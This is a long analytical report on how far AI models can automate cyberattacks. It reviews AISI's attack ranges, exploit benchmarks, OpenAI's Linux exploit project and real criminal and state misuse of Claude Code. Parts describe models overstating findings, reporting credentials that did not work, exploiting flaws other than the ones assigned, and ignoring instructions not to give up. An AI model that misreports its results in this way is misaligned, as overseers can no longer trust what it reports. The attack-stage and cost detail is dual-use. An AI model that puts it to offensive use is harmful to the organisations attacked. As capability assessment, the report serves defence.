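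An unreliable agent can still be useful to a criminal. An agent that succeeds in one of every 16 runs would let the ransomware crew in the earlier example complete 2.5 times as many attacks as it could by hand, provided that none of the failed runs alerted a victim.

### Irregular's multi-stage test

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also evaluated a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI published the results. The model had up to 1,000 turns per challenge. It often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to, and Irregular restarted it from where it had stopped. These restarts hardly count as skilled human help, because they give the model no information about the target and a simple script could perform them.

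GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading defences. It wasn't clearly better than its predecessors. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same challenges, although Irregular ran it with a different harness.

Irregular then tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios in which a model has to coordinate several lines of work, choose correctly between possible attack paths, stay within realistic constraints, and recover when its assumptions about the network turn out to be wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them. The same model could therefore score 80% or zero on a test of whole operations, depending on how hard the scenarios were and what counted as success. The zero is good evidence that the model could not dependably automate operations end to end, despite OpenAI's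 80% result.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average CyScenarioBench scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI has published success rates for whole operations, which makes its results easier to interpret than OpenAI's. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", appears to be the seven-step attack on an industrial control system that AISI described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing a model could use improved its performance by about the same amount. AISI saw no sign of this levelling off, so a model's failure at one computing budget is weak evidence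 that it would fail at a larger one.

No publicly released model had finished "The Last Ones" before April 2026, when AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on "The Last Ones", because GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

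These models could run a long attack without help, and often enough for an attacker to benefit. But the networks were weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a route for the models to find in "The Last Ones", whereas a real network may not have one.

A test by Booz Allen, a US consultancy, suggests that planted flaws can make a model seem more capable than it is. The company ran 18 models as autonomous attackers on what it called a production-grade company network, and scored them from the network's own logs so that a model got no credit for merely claiming success. Every model scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. On a genuine flaw in a large piece of software, all nine models tested scored zero.

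### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also tracks what it calls a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports two of AISI's estimates:

| Date of estimate | Success rate required | Doubling time | Growth per year |
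|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50% or 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI did not know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

The estimates come from a narrow set of tasks, and the growth in task length doesn't measure growth in the number of attacks. AISI also limited the February measurement to 2.5 million tokens per task. In its later test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a defended network, the median run used 29 times as many. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving. The doubling times are therefore better evidence of rapid progress than of what a well-funded attacker could do at any given date.

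### "Zero Energy"

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", which had taken five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", "Zero Energy" had no planted route.

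Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network from AISI's technical report. The network simulated a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran security software. The agent started on a computer connected to the network but had no network account. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to take control of the research section by recovering the main administrator's password for that section in the scrambled form that Windows stores.

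AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve straight successes are much stronger evidence of reliability than one success in 16 attempts. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

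GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This is consistent with AISI's earlier finding that results keep improving with more computing power.

The Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy". Two models solved it the first time AISI used the range.

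Thesis9 pointed out that some coverage compared the five hours spent attacking the network with the five months AISI had needed to build it. A fair comparison would need a team of human experts to attack the same range.

### What the costs show

The newer Astra model's median cost was 61% lower, partly because of a price cut. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices for new input and output that are 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. The price of cached input, meaning text the model has already processed, appears to have fallen by 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at an average of about $2.30 per million. Since new input costs $8 per million and output costs $40, most of the tokens must have been cached input, which costs $0.40 per million.

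If AISI used list prices, and the median cost and median token count describe similar runs, the same run would have cost roughly $240 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. The price cut would then account for less than a third of the drop from $429, and most of the saving would come from the newer model using fewer tokens.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 with no failures, whereas the ransomware crew in the earlier example spent $2,000 on computing for each success. Computing would no longer be a major expense for an attacker who could get such a model without its restrictions. The $168 excludes any cost of dealing with defenders, because "Zero Energy" had none.

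### What made the test easier than a real attack

The test's most important limitation is that it had no active defenders. Automated security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system monitored or responded to its alarms. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed or been removed from the network partway through. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team.

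The protection a security team offers depends on its speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have finished in about a quarter of the 58 hours that Capita took to isolate the first infected computer. A team that met Capita's one-hour target could have interrupted even the fastest run, if the run set off an alarm and someone recognised the alarm as important.

Automated defence might be faster. Alias Robotics claims in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that AI attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when its automated defender closed off connections and changed rules during the attack. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and its attacking agents may have been weaker than the Astra models. But the claim is a good reason to test attackers against defences that respond.

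A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned, because they could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords, but AISI described this as "assumed compromise", as though an attacker had already gained a foothold. The test is therefore poor evidence that the models could have got in from outside.

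AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. This was the right choice for measuring capability, since safeguards would have hidden part of it. The results apply to someone who has the model without those restrictions, such as a thief who has stolen the weights or a user who has bypassed the safeguards, but not to an ordinary customer.

The goal was also only to recover an administrator's password, not to find valuable data, copy it out and lock the owner's files. At Capita, though, the intruder had an administrator's account for more than a week before doing the main damage. Someone who controls that account has usually got past the part that requires the most skill, so this limitation seems less serious than the others.

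Two technical details also favoured the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well with its simulated machines. The test's goal was a credential, so that protection was relevant, though it's unclear how much difference turning it off made. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the machines lacked any patches released from September onwards.

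The network differed from a real company's in other ways that could have made the models' task easier or harder. It was smaller than most and had no cloud services, so there was less to search. But it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, which are often the easiest ways in. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

AISI says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do in this environment, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve their results. But the results don't set a floor for attacks on a real company, because the models might succeed less often with the router mistake corrected and a competent security team on duty.

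### Does this count as end-to-end and reasonably hardened?

The Astra models clearly met one part of OpenAI's definition of end-to-end automation, because they planned the attack themselves from only an objective, and no person directed their steps. Whether they carried out a whole operation depends on where an operation begins and ends, which the definition does not specify.

The test best covered the middle of an intrusion's seven stages, where the models had to explore the network, obtain credentials, gain higher privileges and move between machines. These are the stages that have needed skilled people. The router mistake gave the models the equivalent of first access and a foothold, and the objective stood in for the damage a real intruder would do. It is reasonable to say that the models automated an operation from foothold to control of the network, and that nobody has shown this for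 an operation that starts outside a comparable target.

"Zero Energy" had stricter access controls than Capita. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another website's summary, says the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route to the goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the range might be more secure than many real company networks. He said the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

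"Zero Energy" had strong access controls but was slightly behind on patches. It had monitoring software but nobody to act on the alarms. That seems enough to count as "reasonably hardened", because many real companies would do worse on all three. It is less clear that it meets the unqualified "hardened" standard in OpenAI's Critical level, which also requires a novel strategy.

AISI nevertheless concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of the two models, because the models devised and carried out a new attack from a high-level goal. The experimental research AISI observed is good evidence that the attack was new. But a stricter assessor could object to AISI counting the attack as end-to-end, because the models began inside the network.

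### What a decisive test would add

AISI intends to strengthen the network isolation in the next version of "Zero Energy" and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, to measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards. It also plans to test other developers' models to see whether the result is specific to OpenAI's.

Neither change would add defenders to the test. A stronger test would include a security team that doesn't know when the attack will start and also has to deal with ordinary false alarms. The testers would record how long the team took to notice each run and whether it removed the intruder. They could then compare those times with how long the model needed, and find out whether the model can try again after being discovered.

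A test would also need more than one network. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs were against the same network. If the model exploited the same weakness every time, the 11 runs after the first add little evidence of how it would perform on another company's network. One attempt at each of 12 unfamiliar networks would be more informative about scaling, because scaling an attack requires succeeding against many different victims.

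The most direct test of OpenAI's definition would measure the operator's time. Testers could give one skilled person a week to attack 50 different networks with ordinary hacking tools, then a week to attack 50 comparable networks with the AI system. They would count how many networks the person took over in each week and how many hours of attention each takeover required. AISI's results suggest that the agents would need very little help once inside a network. But none of the tests on these ranges measured how many operations one person could run at once, or how often that person would have to step in when defenders fought back.

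## Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically

A model can reach OpenAI's High level through the vulnerability route by supplying exploits while people run the rest of the operation. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 as High even though, in its tests, they could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets alone. They could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits.

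Working exploits are scarce because a skilled person has had to investigate each flaw separately. Once an exploit exists, it can be used on any machine with the same flaw and a similar setup, so the work of developing it is spread over many victims. A large supply of exploits helps most against well-defended systems, where attackers have lacked a way in. A gang that will attack anyone would have more victims to choose from, but no more staff to carry out the attacks.

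OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack towards a goal, and operating consistently. A model that supplies only the exploits is therefore most dangerous when used by people who already have the other two, such as state agencies and the best criminal groups.

### The steps from a flaw to a usable exploit

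The first step is to *find* the flaw, by reading the code or by feeding the program strange inputs until something looks wrong. Many suspected flaws turn out not to be real. The next step is to *prove* that the flaw can be triggered, usually by producing an input that crashes the program. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but it only lets the attacker stop the program.

To *build an exploit*, the attacker has to turn the crash into a way to make the program run the attacker's commands. Modern systems make this hard by placing data at random positions in memory and running risky code in a sandbox. The exploit also has to be reliable, because a failed attempt may crash the machine and alert its owner. Finally, the attacker has to *use it on a live target*, which means finding out which software version the target runs, reaching the target and avoiding detection.

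*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided the path from reaching a flaw to full control into 16 checkpoints. It tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. Each model received the patch for the flaw and had three attempts of up to 300 turns each, with V8's normal protections switched on. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one attempt.

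| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got out of that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws but fully exploited none of them, so the number of crashes a model can produce is a poor predictor of the number of exploits it can build. It exploited one flaw when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's harness. None of the other seven publicly available models exploited any.

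Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. Even a successful run would not take over a victim's computer, because Chrome has an outer sandbox that ExploitBench leaves out.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

ExploitBench covers one piece of software, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers gave each model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the model didn't have to find the flaw or prove it existed. The model had two hours to build an exploit that retrieved a secret from a protected part of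 the target. An AI judge then checked whether the exploit had used the intended flaw, and the researchers validated the judge against their own reading of 58 runs.

They ran the whole set with standard defences switched off, then repeated the successful cases with defences on.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
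| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

No other model produced more than 15 exploits with defences off, or any with defences on. Ordinary defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's, so the best model succeeded on about 5% of the 898 vulnerabilities with defences on.

Other figures in the study suggest that these scores understate what an attacker could achieve. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 cases and GPT-5.5 in 210, but in many of them the model had exploited a different flaw from the one it was given. Wang and colleagues excluded those cases so that they could compare models on the same flaws, but an attacker could use either flaw. Mythos Preview also kept producing new exploits when the time limit was extended to six hours, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Some of the 898 vulnerabilities may also be impossible to exploit.

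GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per vulnerability, including failures, or about $260 per working exploit with defences off. These runs used versions of the models without the usual safety filters. When OpenAI's filters were on, they blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest.

OpenAI has since reported much higher scores on ExploitGym. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the scores are comparable with GPT-5.5's 13% with defences off only if OpenAI used the same time limit and settings.

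### CVE-Bench and web applications

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model a known flaw to start with. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a model can find the flaw. It uses 40 flaws in open-source web applications such as online shops and publishing systems, each with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The model attacks a running copy of the application and succeeds if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading protected files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. In the "one-day" setting, the model gets a short public description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it has to find the flaw itself.

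The researchers needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and reproduce the exploit. In early 2025, the best AI agents exploited 13% of the flaws when given a description of each one and five attempts.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026, in the harder zero-day setting and without access to the applications' source code. OpenAI measured the model's first-attempt success rate, averaged over three runs. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original result in the zero-day setting as 8%, apparently also for a single attempt, but warns that the published tests followed different procedures. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble transferring the others to its own systems. If the model had failed the other six, it would have scored about 77%.

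The public catalogue listed these flaws in May and June 2024, so a model from 2026 may have read about them in training. "Zero-day" here means only that the tester withholds the flaw's description from the model. OpenAI's experts also considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and the company used the test mainly to measure consistency, which matters because an attacker who has to try many times is easier to detect and pays more. The new model's score hardly differed from the 87% that GPT-5.2-Codex achieved. With 34 tasks and three runs of each, the gap is about three successful runs out of 102, which could easily be chance.

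### Flaws that nobody knew about

Developers have also tried their models on current software, which can show whether a model finds new flaws in a way that benchmarks of old flaws can't. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. According to Anthropic, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. The model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities* noted.

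Mozilla's earlier experiments with language models produced too many false reports to be useful on a large scale. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit the improvement to agents that can write and run their own test cases. Such an agent can discard a suspected bug when it fails to reproduce it. The labour of checking reports had made Carlini and colleagues' browser-extension experiment too expensive for criminals.

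Anthropic reported that many of the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also exploit what it found. In one case it combined four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped both of a browser's sandboxes. It also gained administrator rights on Linux without human help.

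OpenAI's models have produced similar results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* described two previously unknown V8 flaws found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which an attacker could combine to escape V8's sandbox. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI (2026) rated Critical in cybersecurity, found two more zero-days during OpenAI's testing on ExploitBench. The test was meant to use known flaws, but Astra used the unknown ones in its attacks. Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's account, added that Astra scored 100% on the benchmark and that the zero-days were being reported to the software's maintainers.

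### The Linux project

OpenAI's largest published search covered the Linux kernel, which runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how groups of agents divided the work in mid-October:

1. One group picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code.
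2. A second group read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each one on isolated machines, and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. A fourth group built exploits for the most promising flaws, on machines with the standard protections of a common Linux system.

The agents produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The agents also wrote a patch for each. OpenAI did not name the model in its post about the project, but credited GPT-6 Cyber in its launch announcement on 5 November.

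The run used $1.2m worth of AI services, about $1,280 per vulnerability. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* compared this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for an exploit of this kind. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the contests set those prices when such exploits were rare, and OpenAI's figure leaves out the cost of the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch. Even so, the model found far more than an earlier OpenAI model, which had found only 24 such vulnerabilities in June.

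The human review was necessary because in 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed in an early run, they had taken control through a different unknown flaw from the one they were assigned. An attacker could still use these exploits, but including them would have made OpenAI's count of exploitable flaws wrong. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

OpenAI said that 588 of the 948 vulnerabilities were previously unknown, according to NDTV. By the end of the ten-day project, Linux developers had already fixed 61, and people were publicly discussing another 299. That leaves exactly 588, so OpenAI apparently counted a flaw as unknown if nobody had fixed or publicly discussed it by then. If so, other people had found more than a third of the flaws at around the same time. An attacker who stockpiled exploits like these might see many of them stop working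 within weeks.

### What others have confirmed

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that independent verification of the model's results was limited. Some findings have much better evidence than others.

| Finding | Outside confirmation | Resting on the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 22 Firefox flaws | Mozilla rated 14 as high severity | – |
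| Mythos Preview's exploits | Lee and Brumley measured 18 exploits on V8 | The browser attack using four flaws |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, two V8 flaws | Google patched one in July | More than 400 flaws in an unnamed kernel |
| Astra, two zero-days | None reported | Both flaws |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 81 Firefox flaws | Mozilla rated them as high severity and fixed more than 60 | – |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 948 Linux exploits | Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws; outside experts had not seen the new techniques before | The number of working exploits, their cost and their reliability |

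The details about GPT-5.6-Cyber come from The Hacker News (2026), and the number of Firefox fixes comes from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, told Help Net Security that the model found serious flaws that earlier AI models had missed. Mozilla's ratings make the Firefox result the best-supported of OpenAI's claims. But the result concerns flaws, and OpenAI did not claim to have built 81 working exploits.

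The Linux result has the opposite weakness. OpenAI claims 948 exploits, but a fix from Linux developers confirms only that a flaw was real. The outside experts assessed whether ten techniques that OpenAI had identified in a sample of 166 exploits were new, but they did not check all 948 exploits. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the exploits, but it could let an independent group rerun a random sample.

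### Which vulnerabilities are "operationally relevant"?

A flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs can still be useful in a real attack. A better test than the number of users is whether the access gained is worth more than the exploit costs. The industrial security company Dragos ran an AI model against a mock power plant, and the model found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. Few organisations use such software, but Help Net Security quotes Dragos's Rob T. Lee as saying that the flaws exposed the settings that control when the breakers trip. Carlini and colleagues argued that cheap exploits also make obscure programs more worthwhile to attack.

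Flaws that need unusual settings should usually be excluded too. In one ExploitGym case, GPT-5.4 started from a V8 flaw that caused a crash only in a developer version of the software. It managed to exploit the flaw in the normal version, but the exploit stopped working when Wang and colleagues switched the standard protections back on. A flaw that Irregular reported is harder to classify. Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The phone was fully patched, but an attacker would first have to get the victim to install the app and grant the permission.

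An exploit that fails on patched machines can still be relevant, because many machines are unpatched and the vulnerability route doesn't require hardened targets. An exploit that always sets off an alarm is less useful against monitored targets, but none of the tests described here measured whether exploits set off alarms. In ExploitGym, the model could even reset the target and try again after a failure.

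By these standards the 948 Linux exploits are relevant, but less so than one might expect from their number. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, as Hardwareluxx pointed out, so the exploits help with gaining higher privileges but not with first access. Hardwareluxx also describes the kernel that OpenAI examined as a development version, which may contain recent mistakes that most companies' servers do not have yet. Kernel exploits also often need adjusting for each version and configuration. An attacker needs only one working exploit for this stage of an attack, so 948 exploits for the same kernel open up far fewer targets than exploits for 948 different products would.

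Exploits that work over a network are more useful for breaking into a system. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports the results of two tests OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Cyber. The model completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks on widely used business software, including GitLab and PostgreSQL. In the other test, it found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities without access to source code.

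Experts disagree about how much flaws in web applications matter. OpenAI considers them less operationally relevant than flaws in operating systems, and lists this as a limitation of CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues chose web applications because they are prime targets that give attackers access to important services and personal data. Each view fits a different stage of an intrusion. A web flaw may let an intruder in from the internet but give little control once inside, while a kernel flaw may give much more control to an intruder who already has access.

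### From patch to exploit

A patch reveals where the flaw is, because it has to change the faulty code. In open-source software such as Linux, the change is public, sometimes before the corrected version reaches users. An attacker can then skip searching for a flaw and start writing the exploit.

Lee and Brumley tested this situation by giving models the patch. Every model, including those whose runs cost about a dollar, reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The models differed mainly in their ability to build the exploit. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually needed between 110 and 200 turns. On one flaw, it succeeded in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43.

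In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successful runs lasted 55 minutes on average, but the defences were off and the model had a triggering input instead of the patch. An exploit for well-protected software would probably take longer, and someone would have to adapt it to real targets. Still, if a good model can do the work, it seems to take hours, which is consistent with Verizon's account of attackers using AI.

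The effect of faster exploit development depends on how quickly organisations install patches. Suppose attackers used to need 14 days after a patch came out to build an exploit and now need one. An organisation that takes the median 43 days to patch was exposed for 29 days and is now exposed for 42. A US agency that meets CISA's three-day deadline was not exposed before and is now exposed for two days. Going from one day to one hour would add less than a day to either exposure. Faster exploits therefore remove the safety margin of organisations that patch promptly, whereas slow ones were already exposed.

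Automation can also increase the number of patches that attackers turn into exploits. An attacker with one skilled exploit developer has to pick the most valuable flaws. At about $1,400 for a V8 exploit, a well-funded group with access to such a model could attempt an exploit for every important patch.

Attackers also have more patches to choose from. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites Google figures from October 2026 showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number of exploited vulnerabilities had risen similarly. Defenders who use AI to find flaws add to the total, since each patch points to a flaw that remains on every machine without it.

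OpenAI argues that developers now need to generate patches automatically to keep up. Its agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Writing patches faster shortens the wait for a fix, but not the weeks that organisations then take to install it.

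## What attackers and AI agents have done outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies choose their own targets and bear the consequences of their own failures, so their use of AI is more direct evidence about scaling attacks than results from a test network. But most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security services, and attackers rarely leave a record of how long they spent on each victim. To judge each case, it helps to know which stages the AI carried out, how many targets it attacked at once, how well defended they were, what people still decided, and whether anyone could already have done the same at that cost.

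### Extortion with Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and had threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

The AI took part in almost every stage. It searched for weak remote-access systems, collected credentials and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. It then read the stolen financial records, suggested how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion. Using a model to work out what each victim can pay also reduces the work that limited the ransomware crew in the earlier example, although someone still has to collect the money.

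Seventeen victims in a month works out to about ten hours per victim for a person working 40 hours a week. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic did not publish the criminal's working hours or say how many victims paid. The criminal gave the model its instructions and directed it throughout. The search covered thousands of systems, and the victims were organisations that turned out to be vulnerable, so the case is weak evidence about hardened targets. A small gang could have carried out the same attacks without AI, but it seems to be new that one person could do so with AI.

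### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic announced its second major case, which involved a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and broke into several. Anthropic said AI had automated 80% to 90% of the operation, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025).

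Those percentages are Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the hands-on work, not of the time it saved. If they did measure skilled working hours, and nothing else limited the group, the same people could have run five to ten times as many attacks. By Anthropic's account, people picked the targets and made about four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation and which data to take. Both this account and the percentages contradict Newsmax's description of the case as the start of "fully autonomous" attacks.

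The model also overstated its findings, and sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Someone had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking used up some of the skilled labor that automation was supposed to save, as it had in the browser-extension experiment.

Outside researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. He also thought the techniques were ordinary and that existing products could detect them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic also sells the models,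 so its account of their power is partly advertising.

Tentler's objection has weakened since then because several other companies have reported attackers using AI agents in similar ways. Those reports make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, but they don't confirm the figure of 80% to 90%. The group relied mostly on common hacking tools, so a state with enough trained staff could have attacked 30 organisations by hand. Any gain from AI was in saved labour, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the labour needed with and without it.

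### A server that turned patches into attacks

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google had still not widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. Google's assessment had changed by 16 November, when its Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose title states that agentic activity has crossed "a significant threshold".

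The main evidence was a server an attacker had left open to the internet. It held a system called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw the patch fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said it was the first case her team had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence, from finding the vulnerability to gaining unauthorised access.

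The published evidence does not fully support the last part of her claim. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google did not explicitly establish that the stolen data came from an exploit the system had built. Google also did not publish the number of victims. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* noted that the published data do not show how many French sites the operator broke into. Russian-language comments on the server are poor evidence of where the operator came from.

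The system exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed, so its targets were websites whose owners had not yet installed the patch. One of the scripts removed other attackers' webshells, which are small programs that give an intruder control of a web server. The operator evidently expected to find servers that others had already broken into, and such servers are not well secured.

People have compared patches by hand for decades. With exploit_agent, an attacker could do this continuously for many applications without employing an expert for each one. The operator still had to choose the software and the kind of victim. Google did not publish what the system cost to run or how often its exploits worked, and readers would need both figures to judge whether it removed a bottleneck.

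AI also produces many exploits that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. Help Net Security reported that defenders had to check each one. Attackers can find out which exploits work by trying them on strangers' servers, so the fakes may burden defenders more than attackers.

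### The PaperCut campaign

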